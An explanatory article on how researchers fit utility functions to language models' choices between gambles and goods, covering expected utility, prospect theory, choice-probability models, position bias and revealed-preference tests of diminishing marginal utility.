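# Fitting utility functions to language model choices, and whether diminishing marginal utility holds

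## Utility, diminishing marginal utility and prospect theory

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Economists use these functions to summarise a person's choices and predict later ones. If someone prefers $80 for certain to an even chance of $200, for example, an economist looks for a function that gives the $80 a higher value than the gamble. Researchers now apply this method to large language models. They give a model a series of choices between gambles, portfolios or quantities of goods, and fit the function that best accounts for its answers.

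Textbook economics usually assumes that each extra unit of a good adds less utility than the unit before it. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, and it makes the utility function concave, meaning that the curve flattens as the amount grows. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, fitted many families of curves to the choices of six language models and reported that the best fits were often not concave. How surprising that is depends on what concavity means and how much of economics requires it.

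### The shape of a utility curve

Marginal utility is the utility that one more unit adds. The table shows three utility functions for the same sums of money, each scaled so that $0 has a utility of 0 and $400 has a utility of 20.

| Amount | Concave (√x) | Added by last $100 | Linear (x/20) | Added by last $100 | Convex (x²/8,000) | Added by last $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 | – |
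| $100 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 5 | 5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| $200 | 14.1 | 4.1 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 3.75 |
| $300 | 17.3 | 3.2 | 15 | 5 | 11.25 | 6.25 |
| $400 | 20.0 | 2.7 | 20 | 5 | 20 | 8.75 |

On the concave curve, the first $100 adds 10 units of utility and the fourth $100 adds 2.7. On the convex curve, each additional $100 adds more than the one before. A curve can also be straight, or concave over part of its range and convex elsewhere, so a curve that is not concave is not necessarily convex.

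Daniel Bernoulli's *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738) proposed that money has diminishing marginal utility, with the utility of a small gain inversely proportional to the wealth a person already has. This gives dy = b·dx/x, where x is wealth, y is utility and b is a constant. Integrating from a starting wealth a gives y = b·log(x/a), so every doubling of wealth adds the same utility. Bernoulli allowed for exceptions. For example, a rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom may value that second sum more than a poorer man would.

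### Expected utility and risk aversion

Bernoulli wanted to know what a gamble is worth. The accepted answer was its average payoff, and he thought a simple case refuted it. A very poor man holds a ticket that will pay either nothing or 20,000 ducats, with equal chances. He would not be foolish to sell it for 9,000, Bernoulli argued, while a rich man would be foolish to refuse it at that price. So the same ticket has different values for different owners. Bernoulli's remedy was to average the utilities of the outcomes instead of the outcomes themselves. The result is expected utility:

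U = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + …

where outcome x₁ has probability p₁, and so on.

In his own example, two players each own 100 ducats and each stakes 50 on a fair, even bet, so each will end with 50 or 150, an average of 100. On the logarithmic curve, falling from 100 to 50 lowers utility by 0.69 (with natural logarithms and b = 1), while rising from 100 to 150 adds only 0.41. The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sure amount that a chooser values as much as the lottery. Here it is √(50 × 150), or about 87 ducats. The 13 ducats between it and the average payoff are the risk premium. For a player who starts with 200 ducats and makes the same bet, the premium shrinks to about 6.

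With linear utility, the certainty equivalent of the first bet is exactly 100. With the convex function u(x) = x², it is about 112, so this player would pay to gamble. Any concave curve, not just the logarithm, is steeper over the 50 ducats below the starting point than over the 50 above it, so losing an even bet takes away more utility than winning it adds. A person is risk-averse if they prefer a sure amount to any gamble with that amount as its average payoff. *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) notes that, within expected utility theory, this is equivalent to having a concave utility function.

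Concavity also explains why insurance exists. Bernoulli imagined a merchant, Caius, shipping goods worth 10,000 rubles from Amsterdam to St Petersburg at a time of year when 5 in 100 ships sink. The average loss is 500 rubles and the premium is 800. With logarithmic utility, Caius should buy the insurance if the rest of his fortune is below about 5,043 rubles, and an insurer who also has logarithmic utility should sell it if he owns more than about 14,243. Under these conditions, the contract raises expected utility for both sides, even though the premium exceeds the average loss.

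### Where economics needs a concave curve

Much of economics does not assume diminishing marginal utility. For choices without risk, a utility function only ranks the options, so any other function that preserves the order works equally well. All three functions in the table rank the five sums in the same order, and a person choosing between sure sums will take the larger one under any of them. Demand theory moved in this direction in the first half of the twentieth century. St John (2025) recounts in *Von Neumann and Morgenstern's Cardinal Measure of Utility* that economists came to assume only that consumers could say which bundle of goods they preferred. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) takes its definition of rational choice from Hal Varian's 1992 textbook, where the axioms are completeness, reflexivity, monotonicity, transitivity and continuity, but not concavity.

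Consumer theory usually also assumes a preference for mixtures, which is easy to confuse with diminishing marginal utility. Suppose the utility of a bundle is the number of loaves of bread times the number of bottles of wine. Nine loaves and one bottle score 9, as do one loaf and nine bottles, but five of each score 25, so this consumer prefers a mixture. Yet the marginal utility of bread doesn't fall as loaves are added. With five bottles, every extra loaf adds 5. Squaring the utility function makes the marginal utility of bread rise, but doesn't change the ranking of bundles, so the consumer still prefers mixtures.

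*Risky Curves* (Friedman and Sunder, 2011) reports that Alfred Marshall and other late nineteenth-century economists derived falling demand curves from diminishing marginal utility. In 1948, the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage replied that Marshall had not needed diminishing marginal utility. *Friedman's Risky Methodology* (Starmer, 2004) reproduces a passage in which they added that the analysis of riskless choice does not need "any quantitative concept of utility".

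Diminishing marginal utility means that going from $100 to $200 adds more utility than going from $200 to $300. A ranking of sums doesn't show how large these steps are, but choices under risk can. If the utility of $0 is set at 0 and that of $400 at 1, the utility of $100 is the probability at which a person finds a chance of winning $400, and otherwise nothing, exactly as good as $100 for certain. That probability would be 0.5, 0.25 and 0.0625 for the three functions in the table, so choosers who agree completely about sure sums can disagree about lotteries.

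The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern put this kind of measurement on a formal footing in the 1940s. They proved that a chooser behaves as if maximising expected utility whenever the chooser's preferences obey a few axioms. In Starmer's version there are three:

- Ordering: the chooser can rank any two lotteries, and the rankings contain no cycles.
- Continuity: for any lottery that ranks between two others, some probability mixture of the better and the worse one is exactly as good.
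- Independence: a component that two lotteries share makes no difference to the choice between them.

The resulting numbers are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit, like temperatures, and changing either cannot turn a concave curve into a convex one. Economists still dispute whether the curve measures the value of extra money or only an attitude to risk. *What's in a u?* (Alaoui and Penta, 2025) traces this debate back to the 1950s.

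The axioms don't require concavity. The player with u(x) = x², who pays to gamble, satisfies them all. Kahneman and Tversky therefore list concavity as a further assumption, which most economic applications add to the basic theory. Friedman and Savage's 1948 utility curve has both concave and convex stretches, which let them explain within expected utility theory why the same person buys insurance and also gambles.

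Textbooks can therefore fairly be said to require a concave curve only in the applied theory of risk. Holt and Laury, in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, call risk aversion a fundamental element in the standard theories of lottery choice, asset valuation, contracts and insurance. These theories assume risk aversion because people seem to behave that way, and a chooser who is not risk-averse has an unusual taste for risk but is not inconsistent.

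Even for people, the degree of curvature varies a great deal with the question. *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited* estimates it from hypothetical choices about risk, saving, inequality and giving. The median curvature parameters range from 0.6 to 13.2. A value of 0 means a straight line and, for choices about risk, 1 means Bernoulli's logarithm. Curvature was strongest for altruism and weakest for the timing of consumption.

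### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky thought the problem lay in defining utility over final wealth, whatever the shape of the curve. They asked 70 people to imagine that they had been given 1,000 Israeli pounds, about a third of a typical family's monthly income, and had to choose between another 500 for certain and an even chance of another 1,000. In this group, 84 per cent chose the sure gain. A second group, of 68, imagined having been given 2,000 and chose between a certain loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000. In that group, 69 per cent chose the gamble. Both problems offer the same final wealth, either 1,500 for certain or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000, so no utility function over final wealth can produce both majorities.

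In prospect theory, their alternative, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which is usually what they have now. A given change matters less the farther an outcome already is from that point, a principle the two later named diminishing sensitivity. For example, the difference between winning 100 and winning 200 seems larger than the difference between winning 1,100 and winning 1,200, and the same is true of losses.

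One pair of problems tests this. In the first, 82 per cent of 68 people chose a 25 per cent chance of 4,000 plus a separate 25 per cent chance of 2,000 over a 25 per cent chance of 6,000. When the same sums were losses, 70 per cent of 64 people preferred the single large one. Every outcome has the same probability, so the weight people give to a 25 per cent chance cancels out of the comparison. The majority choices therefore imply that the value of 6,000 is less than the values of 4,000 and 2,000 added together, and that losing 6,000 is less bad than the two smaller losses valued separately and added.

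Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the curve the form that most later work uses:

v(x) = x^α for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses (x < 0)

The exponents α and β set the curvature for gains and losses, and values below 1 mean diminishing sensitivity. The multiplier λ measures loss aversion, the extra weight of a loss relative to an equal gain. To estimate them, Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford and measured their certainty equivalents for 56 gambles, half with gains and half with losses. Students chose between each gamble and each of seven sure amounts, then did the same with a narrower set of seven to refine the answer. In further problems that mixed gains and losses, the typical student accepted a 50% chance of losing $100 only if the other 50% offered a gain of at least $202. The median estimates were 0.88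 for both exponents and 2.25 for λ.

With those values, the curve assigns the following utilities to successive steps of $100.

| Step | Utility added |
|---|---|
| from −$200 to −$100 | 108.8 |
| from −$100 to $0 | 129.5 |
| from $0 to $100 | 57.5 |
| from $100 to $200 | 48.4 |

Above the reference point, each step up adds less value than the one before, so the curve is concave for gains. Below it, each step up toward zero adds more than the one before, so the curve is convex for losses and therefore not concave everywhere. This is entirely due to the exponent for losses. Loss aversion is compatible with concavity because it only makes the slope drop abruptly at zero. With both exponents at 1 and λ at 2.25, the curve would be two straight lines, and marginal utility would never rise.

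Choices among gains alone may therefore never reveal the convex half of the value function, which covers losses. But people may not treat an amount as a gain just because it is described as one. Kahneman and Tversky describe a person who has just lost 2,000 in a business venture and can now choose between 1,000 for certain and an even chance of 2,000 or nothing. If the person has not yet adjusted to the loss, they may see this as a choice between a certain loss of 1,000 and an even chance of losing 2,000 or nothing, and therefore gamble.

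The theory's other component is probability weighting: people treat stated probabilities as larger or smaller than they are when they value a lottery. For a gamble with a single prize, Tversky and Kahneman replaced the probability p by

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

and estimated γ at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For gains, a chance of 5 per cent then counts as about 13 per cent, one of 50 per cent as 42, and one of 95 per cent as 79.

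When people weight probabilities, risk aversion is no longer equivalent to a concave utility function. The median student valued an even chance of $200 at $76. An exponent of 0.88 alone would give about $91, so the mild curvature of the value function explains less than half of the $24 discount from the average payoff, and probability weighting explains most of it. At low probabilities, weighting has the opposite effect. The students valued a 5 per cent chance of $100 at $14, nearly three times its average payoff, although their value function for gains was concave. An analyst who could adjust only the utility curve would have to make it convex somewhere to explain that valuation.

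For losses, the students mostly did the opposite of what they did for gains. They gambled to avoid likely losses and played safe against unlikely ones, and 22 of the 25 showed the whole fourfold pattern. This pattern is more reliable than the fitted parameters, which come from a small group of students who received a flat fee whatever they chose. Answers to the same gamble in different sessions correlated at only 0.55 on average, and Tversky and Kahneman trusted the qualitative results more than the fitted numbers. In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) fitted the same two formulas to language models' certainty equivalents and compared the results with estimates from the classic human experiments.

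## How a utility function is fitted to a model's choices

Most studies that fit utility functions to language models follow the same procedure. Researchers write many pairs of options, require the model to answer A or B, and ask again with the order swapped. They turn the answers into choice probabilities, pick a family of utility curves, and find the curve in that family that best fits the probabilities. Some then check whether the curve also predicts choices left out of the fitting.

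### Menus and answers

Wang and colleagues generated their menus at random. For each lottery, a program drew an average payoff between $100 and $1,000, a probability between 20 and 80 per cent for the larger prize, and a smaller prize of up to 80 per cent of the average. These three values determined the larger prize. In one set of 10,000 menus, both lotteries had the same average payoff, and in a second set of 10,000 the averages could differ. Within expected utility theory, a consistent preference for the safer or the riskier lottery in the first set is evidence that the utility function is curved.

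The options can also be events instead of sums of money. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a kayak or a fall in global poverty. The prompt showed two of them, asked which the model would prefer, and told it to respond with only "A" or "B". Models do not always comply, so Wang and colleagues searched each response for a letter, asked up to five times, and discarded the menu if no letter appeared. Some of their models had not been trained to follow instructions, so the prompt had to include sample questions and answers. These samples used placeholder letters instead of amounts to avoid hinting at a preference.

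Language models pick their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same question differently each time. Mazeika and colleagues put each prompt to the model ten times. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered a choice between a 50% chance of 20 game tokens and a sure amount. They tested eleven sure amounts, from 5 to 15, and asked about each one 50 times. If a model's true probability of choosing the lottery is 50%, the standard error of the estimated probability is 16 percentage points with ten answers and 7 with fifty.

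### Position bias

A model may also choose an option because of its label or its place in the list. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, and it answered A whichever option was listed first. In both orders, it chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. They concluded that models use "always A" to express indifference when they have to pick a letter. Averaging over the two orders turns such answers into an even split, and across many models this improved the held-out accuracy of the fitted utilities.

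But averaging can also make a real preference look like indifference. Researchers often measure choice probabilities in log-odds, the logarithm of P/(1 − P), where 0 means an even split. Suppose a model prefers X to Y by 2 on this scale, so that it would choose X 88 per cent of the time if position had no effect. Suppose also that coming first adds 5 to an option's log-odds and coming second subtracts 5. The model then chooses X 99.9 per cent of the time when X is first (log-odds of 7) and 5 per cent of the time when it is second (log-odds of −3), for an average of 52 per cent.

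*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses this effect in language models that judge other models' answers. Averaging over both orders removes the advantage of being shown first, but it makes the judge look less sensitive to quality than it is. When the two answers are nearly equal in quality, the estimated sensitivity is about 1 − D² times the true value, where D is the probability of picking the first of two equally good answers minus the probability of picking the second. If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90 per cent of the time, D is 0.8 and the estimated sensitivity is about 36 per cent of the true value.

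The remedy is to average the log-odds instead of the probabilities. In the example, the average of 7 and −3 is 2, which is the true preference. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* applies this correction where exact probabilities are available. With sampled answers, the log-odds are infinite whenever a model gives the same answer every time, so researchers can instead add a constant for position to the equation they fit. That constant may not hold for other questions. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), the same model favoured the second option by 3.6 percentage points in one set of comparisons and showed almost no bias in another.

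### From choice probabilities to utilities

A fit needs a rule that connects utilities to choice probabilities. The most common is the logistic rule:

P(risky) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b[U(R) − U(S)]))

Here U(R) and U(S) are the expected utilities of the risky and the safe option, and b measures how closely the choices follow the utilities. If b is 0, the chooser is equally likely to take either option. If b is very large, the chooser almost always takes the option with the higher expected utility, however small the difference.

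Mazeika and colleagues used the Thurstonian rule instead. Each outcome's utility is a bell curve with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the chooser draws a value from each curve and takes the outcome with the higher draw:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the chooser prefers x 76 per cent of the time. If both standard deviations are 3, this falls to 59 per cent.

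Both rules are random utility models, but they assume different noise distributions. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) sets out the standard result that normally distributed noise leads to the Thurstonian rule, while noise from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, leads to the logistic one. Mazeika and colleagues did not assume a particular family of utility curves when fitting the model. They fitted a separate mean for each outcome, so the utility of $10 was not tied to that of $500,000. This let them look for a pattern afterwards, and they found a logarithmic curve for some quantities.

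### A worked example

Most lottery studies choose a family first. CRRA utility has a single parameter, r:

u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1 − r), or log x if r = 1

Suppose a model chooses between a sure $40 and a lottery with a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. For r below 1, the lottery's certainty equivalent is 100 × 0.5^(1/(1−r)) dollars. At r = 0.5 this is $25, so the sure $40 has higher utility. At r = −0.5 it is about $63, so the lottery has higher utility. The two options have equal utility at r ≈ 0.24.

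Without noise, choosing the sure $40 would show only that r is above 0.24. Offering other sure amounts narrows the range. A chooser who takes the lottery over $30 but not over $40 has an r between 0.24 and 0.42, and offering $35 would split that range at 0.34. If r is 1 or more, CRRA utility at $0 is minus infinity, so the chooser prefers any positive sure amount to a lottery that might pay nothing. Distinguishing between such choosers therefore requires lotteries without a zero payoff.

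Fitting noisy choices requires estimating b as well as r. The table compares two choosers on a scale where $0 has a utility of 0 and $100 has a utility of 1.

| Sure amount | r at which the choice switches | Chooses lottery if r = 0.5, b = 10 | Chooses lottery if r = 0.3, b = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0.57 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| $30 | 0.42 | 38% | 97% |
| $40 | 0.24 | 21% | 21% |
| $50 | 0 | 11% | 0.3% |
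| $60 | −0.36 | 6% | under 0.1% |

When the sure amount is $40, a strongly risk-averse chooser with a lot of noise and a mildly risk-averse one with little noise behave identically, but they behave differently on the other menus. Roughly, the sure amount at which choices split evenly determines r, and how quickly the choices change around that amount determines b.

A choice between two options is most informative when the model picks each about half the time. In a logistic fit, the information from one answer is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the model picks a given option. This is 0.25 at an even split and about 0.01 when the model picks one option 99 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues therefore chose their pairs in rounds, favouring outcomes that had close fitted utilities and that they had not yet compared often.

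Some models' choices have almost no noise. If a model always takes the lottery over $30 and never over $40, every r between 0.24 and 0.42 fits perfectly once b is large enough, so the answers give a range for r and only a lower limit for b. Mikaelson and colleagues often ran into this problem. In one of their experiments, where the lottery's average payoff was 10 game tokens, several models had an estimated certainty equivalent of 9.5, with a 95 per cent interval from 9.02 to 9.98. This interval covers essentially the whole gap between two neighbouring sure amounts, and repeating the same questions would not have narrowed it.

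### Estimating the parameters

Maximum likelihood estimation finds the parameters that make the observed answers most probable. Suppose a model answers each of two menus 20 times, choosing the lottery 13 times when the alternative is $20 and 4 times when it is $40. For any pair of r and b, the logistic rule gives the probability of each answer, and the log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. It is −23.0 for r = 0.5 and b = 10, and −71.6 for r = 0.3 and b = 50, so the first pair fits much better. A computer search finds the best pair, here r ≈ 0.49 and b ≈ 10.8.

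Wang and colleagues used Bayesian sampling instead. This method starts from a prior, a distribution of how plausible each parameter value is before any answers are collected. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood and draws thousands of parameter values from the resulting distribution. The spread of the draws shows how uncertain the estimate is. Wang and colleagues also chose sampling because the likelihood has several peaks for many of their curves, and a search for the maximum can stop at the wrong one.

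A prior can determine the shape of the fitted curve regardless of the data. Wang and colleagues used a prior that allows only positive values for the CRRA utility parameter, so their CRRA curves had to be concave whatever the model chose. Their estimates of b also need caution, because the paper gives the same value (0.883) and the same wide interval (0.12 to 4.55) for two different models in Alibaba's Qwen family, which is probably a copying error.

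CRRA utility combined with the logistic rule can also fail to identify risk preferences, a result that *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* attributes to 2018 work by the economists Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester. In a choice between a lottery with an even chance of $100 or $10 and a sure $40, with b = 1 and utility in the units of the CRRA formula, the probability of choosing the lottery falls from nearly 100 per cent to about 44 as r rises from 0. It then climbs back towards 50 because the utility differences shrink towards zero. An r of 0.75 and an r of 1.2 both give between 45 and 46 per cent, and at r = 3 the rule predicts that an extremely cautious chooser will pick almost at random. Scaling utility from 0 to 1 between the menu's worst and best payoffs avoids the problem in this example. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* avoids it with a utility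 function in which the difference between two options changes linearly with the risk parameter.

### Measuring the fit

Fitting produces a best value of r even for a model that answers at random, so the estimate means little until researchers know how well the curve fits. They commonly use three measures of fit.

Held-out accuracy is the easiest measure to interpret. Researchers set some menus aside, fit the curve to the rest, and count how often the model chose the option with the higher fitted utility in the menus they set aside. Random guessing scores 50 per cent, but the appropriate baseline is sometimes higher. If a model takes the safer option 80 per cent of the time, always predicting the safer option scores 80 per cent without any utility function.

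McFadden's pseudo-R² compares log-likelihoods:

pseudo-R² = 1 − LL(fitted) / LL(null)

The null model ignores what the options offer and uses only the overall share of each answer. A value of 0 means the fitted curve predicts no better than the null model, and 1 means it predicts every answer with certainty.

The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, helps to choose between curves with different numbers of parameters:

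BIC = k·log(n) − 2·LL

where k is the number of parameters and n is the number of answers. Lower is better. An extra parameter always lets a curve fit the same answers at least as well, and the first term charges for it.

In the example with 40 answers, the best CRRA curve exactly reproduces both observed shares of the more common answer, 65 and 80 per cent. Yet its pseudo-R² is only 0.16, and it correctly predicts only 29 (72.5 per cent) of the 40 answers it was fitted to. The other 11 are noise that no curve could predict. A low score can mean that the curve has the wrong shape or that the model answers erratically, and comparing several curves on the same answers helps to tell which. Here, linear utility with its own best b has a BIC of 59.0, against 53.3 for the CRRA curve, so the CRRA curve does better even after the penalty for its extra parameter.

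### Reading the model's scores

Language models choose their words by a formula with the same form as the logistic rule. At each step, a model gives every possible next token, a word or part of a word, a logit score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where zᵢ is the score of token i and the sum runs over all tokens. T is the temperature, a setting that makes the output more random as it rises. If only the tokens A and B count, this becomes

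P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_A − z_B)/T))

This is the logistic rule, where the gap between the two scores replaces the utility difference and 1/T replaces b. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the softmax formula corresponds to multinomial logit in choice theory, and that machine-learning researchers use "logits" for the raw scores that go into the formula.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* proves in full that softmax sampling at temperature T is equivalent to adding independent Gumbel noise, multiplied by T, to every token's score and picking the token with the highest total. If one token's noise is held fixed, the probability that every other token has a lower total is a product of one term for each of those other tokens. Averaging that product over the distribution of the fixed token's noise gives exactly its softmax probability.

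Researchers who can see the scores don't need to estimate probabilities from repeated answers, because one run of the model gives the exact gap between the scores for A and B, at any temperature. This helps most when preferences are strong. At a temperature of 1, gaps of 7 and 12 both make the model answer A more than 99.9 per cent of the time, so 20 sampled answers would almost certainly all be A in either case. The scores show that the second preference is much stronger. Researchers can also regress the gaps directly on what the options offer.

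*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025), which collects ratings from 0 to 5, also found that reading token scores almost eliminated unusable answers. But companies often hide these scores. OpenAI's interface returned only the 20 most likely tokens in that study, and researchers often have to count answers instead when they study closed models.

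The equivalence holds for everything a model writes, so it does not show that the model has preferences. After the words "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" has the highest score and therefore the highest "utility", but this is not evidence that the model likes Paris. To read the scores as preferences, researchers have to assume that the gap between A and B, once corrected for position, depends only on what the options offer, and that a given difference in utility produces the same gap in every menu. Either assumption can fail, and *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* treats both as restrictions to test. Its claims also cover only single-token answers. If a model reasons in writing first, much of the randomness may enter through the reasoning, and the scores for the final letter will not capture it.

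### Shapes fixed in advance

A fitted utility function can only take a shape that the chosen equation allows. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose between hotel rooms in 240 pairs. The rooms differed in price, floor, view and four other features. The fitted equation makes a room's utility a weighted sum of its features, and the willingness to pay for a feature is its weight relative to the weight of price. GPT-4o, for example, would pay about 11 Hong Kong dollars more per floor. Because the equation is linear, the 11th floor has to add as much utility as the 26th, so the fit could not have shown diminishing marginal utility whatever the models chose.

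The pseudo-R² was 0.63 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.92 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These values measure how much better the linear equation fits than one that ignores the features, so they do not show whether a curve would fit better still. Reusens and colleagues also did not hold back any choices for testing, because they wanted to explain the choices rather than predict new ones. They left out four smaller models after finding poor fits, a strong tendency to pick the first option, and equations in which a higher price made a room more attractive, so the high values describe only the models that suited the method.

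Studies that fit only CRRA utility leave the shape of the curve more open. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) uses CRRA to compare language models' simulated choices in lottery games with human participants' choices. Unless a prior or some other restriction prevents it, the estimate of r can be positive, zero or negative, so the choices determine whether the fitted curve is concave, linear or convex. But a single r cannot describe a curve that is concave over one range and convex over another, like Friedman and Savage's. If a model had such a curve, the fit would return one compromise value, and only a comparison with other utility families would reveal that CRRA was a poor fit.

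Mikaelson and colleagues did not fit a utility function because, in their view, earlier studies of language models, including that of Wang and colleagues, do not support a single stable one. Instead, they modelled the probability of taking the sure amount as a logistic function of its size and reported the certainty equivalent, the amount at which that probability is 50 per cent. This method needs no assumption about the shape of the utility curve, but the result is less informative. A certainty equivalent below the average payoff could come from diminishing marginal utility or from a separate dislike of risk, and they did not try to tell the two apart.

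## What choices can reveal about the curve, in theory

Utility curves of different shapes can predict exactly the same choices. When they do, collecting more choices of the same kind won't show which shape is right. How often this happens depends on the type of choice and on what researchers assume about probabilities and noise.

### Choices without risk

Choices without risk only rank the options, so we can't use them to determine whether a utility curve is concave or convex. If U = √a + √b predicts every choice between bundles of a apples and b bananas, so does U⁴. With n of each fruit, U is 2√n, which rises more and more slowly as n grows, while U⁴ is 16n², which rises faster and faster.

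Researchers can still infer curvature from riskless choices if they assume that utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each good. This assumption rules out U⁴ and every other transformation of U except a change of zero point or unit. The concavity then depends on the assumption as much as on the choices. Expected utility is also a sum, with one term for each outcome, but there the independence axiom gives a reason for adding the terms.

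### Choices from ordinary budgets

Economists often study consumers who divide a budget between goods at given prices. A consumer who buys one bundle when another was affordable reveals a preference for the first, and the preference is strict if the other bundle would have cost less. Under the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), if a chain of purchases reveals that bundle X is at least as good as bundle Y, no purchase may reveal a strict preference for Y over X.

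Suppose a consumer with $100 buys 20 units of A and 40 of B when A costs $1 and B costs $2, but buys 40 of A and 20 of B when the prices are swapped. Each time, the other bundle would have cost only $80, so if utility rises with quantity, each bundle must have strictly higher utility than the other. No such utility function can explain both purchases.

The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how serious such violations are. It is the largest share of each budget at which all the violations disappear. The CCEI is 0.8 in this example, and a consumer who satisfies GARP scores 1. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) interprets a score of e to mean that the consumer wastes up to a fraction 1 − e of the budget through inconsistency.

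The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that GARP is the only restriction that utility maximisation places on data like these. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) presents a version of the theorem in which any finite set of purchases that satisfies GARP fits a continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function. Data that fit a sensible utility function therefore also fit a concave one, so they cannot reject concavity.

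The proof constructs the function. For each purchase xᵗ at prices pᵗ, GARP guarantees a number uᵗ and a positive number λᵗ such that the following function explains all the purchases:

U(x) = the smallest of uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(x − xᵗ) over all purchases t

Each expression is linear in x, and the smallest of several linear functions is always concave.

To see why purchases don't reveal convex curves, consider a consumer with utility a² + b². The marginal utility of each good rises as the consumer buys more of it, so the consumer always spends the whole budget on the cheaper good. A consumer with the linear utility a + b does the same. Their purchases can differ only when the prices are equal, because the linear consumer is then indifferent between all the bundles on the budget line and might buy any of them.

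Choices from other menus can distinguish these two consumers. Offered 100 units of A or a bundle with 52 of each good, the first consumer takes the 100 units (utility of 10,000 against 5,408) and the second takes the bundle (100 against 104). The first consumer also prefers 100 units of B to the bundle. Someone with a taste for mixtures could not make both of the first consumer's choices, because they would find 50 of each good at least as good as the worse of the two extremes, and the bundle has more of both goods than that. *Revealed Convex Preference* (Quah and Tang, 2026) derives a general test for this taste and confirms that it can be stricter than GARP when budgets are not linear.

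Afriat's theorem also concerns utility over bundles, not the curve u inside expected utility. Suppose someone buys payoffs in two accounts, A and B, and a coin toss decides which account pays. They have 100 points to spend, and each dollar of payoff costs 1 point in A and 2 in B. They choose $40 in A and $30 in B. If that choice maximises expected utility, the marginal utility of money at $40 is half what it is at $30. With 345 points and prices of 4 and 5, the same person chooses $50 in A and $29 in B so, on the same assumption, marginal utility at $50 is four-fifths of what it is at $29.

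On a concave curve, marginal utility at $29 would be at least as high as at $30. Marginal utility would then have to be higher at $50 than at $40, which contradicts concavity. The two choices satisfy GARP, so some concave function of the two payoffs together fits them, but expected utility with a concave curve does not. Dziewulski and colleagues list separate tests for expected utility with and without concavity. Choices that pass the test without concavity but fail the test with it would be evidence against diminishing marginal utility.

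### Caution over small stakes

Suppose someone maximises expected utility, has a concave utility curve over total wealth, and would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth. The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that this person must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

If the last $100 of the person's wealth is worth one unit of utility, the next $110 adds at most one unit, because they refuse the bet. They would refuse again after gaining that $110, so the $110 after it adds at most 10/11 of a unit, the one after that at most 100/121, and so on. All possible gains together add at most 11 units. Below the person's current wealth, each $100 is worth at least 10 per cent more utility than the $100 two steps above it. A loss of $1,000 therefore removes at least 2 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.21 + 1.331 + 1.4641), or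 12.2 units, which is more than any equally likely gain could add.

Hardly anyone is that cautious about $1,000, so refusing the small bet must usually have a cause other than diminishing marginal utility, such as loss aversion. For someone with logarithmic utility and wealth of $50,000, the small bet's risk lowers its value by about 11 cents, while the average gain is $5. Someone with that wealth would need a CRRA parameter of at least about 45 to turn the bet down.

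Language models have no wealth, and most lottery studies apply the utility function to the payoffs alone, so Rabin's argument doesn't make those fits absurd. But a curve fitted to cautious choices over a few hundred dollars, or ten game tokens, is poor evidence that the marginal utility of wealth diminishes.

### Caution with a straight curve

People can also be risk-averse when their utility is linear. In the dual theory that the economist Menahem Yaari published in 1987, all risk aversion comes from how people weight probabilities. If someone with linear utility gives the better of two equally likely outcomes a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.5, they value an even chance of $100 or nothing at $40. An expected utility maximiser with a CRRA parameter of 0.24 values the gamble at the same amount.

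Adding $100 to both payoffs distinguishes the two choosers. The first values an even chance of $200 or $100 at $140, and the second values it at about $148. Varying the probabilities also helps. But researchers who fit only a utility curve will attribute all of a model's caution to diminishing marginal utility, even if none of it has that cause.

### Assumptions about noise

Estimates of risk aversion also depend on how researchers model noise. Apesteguia and Ballester show that when two choosers have the same noise, the more risk-averse one can take the risky option more often. Estimating each chooser's noise separately might fix this problem.

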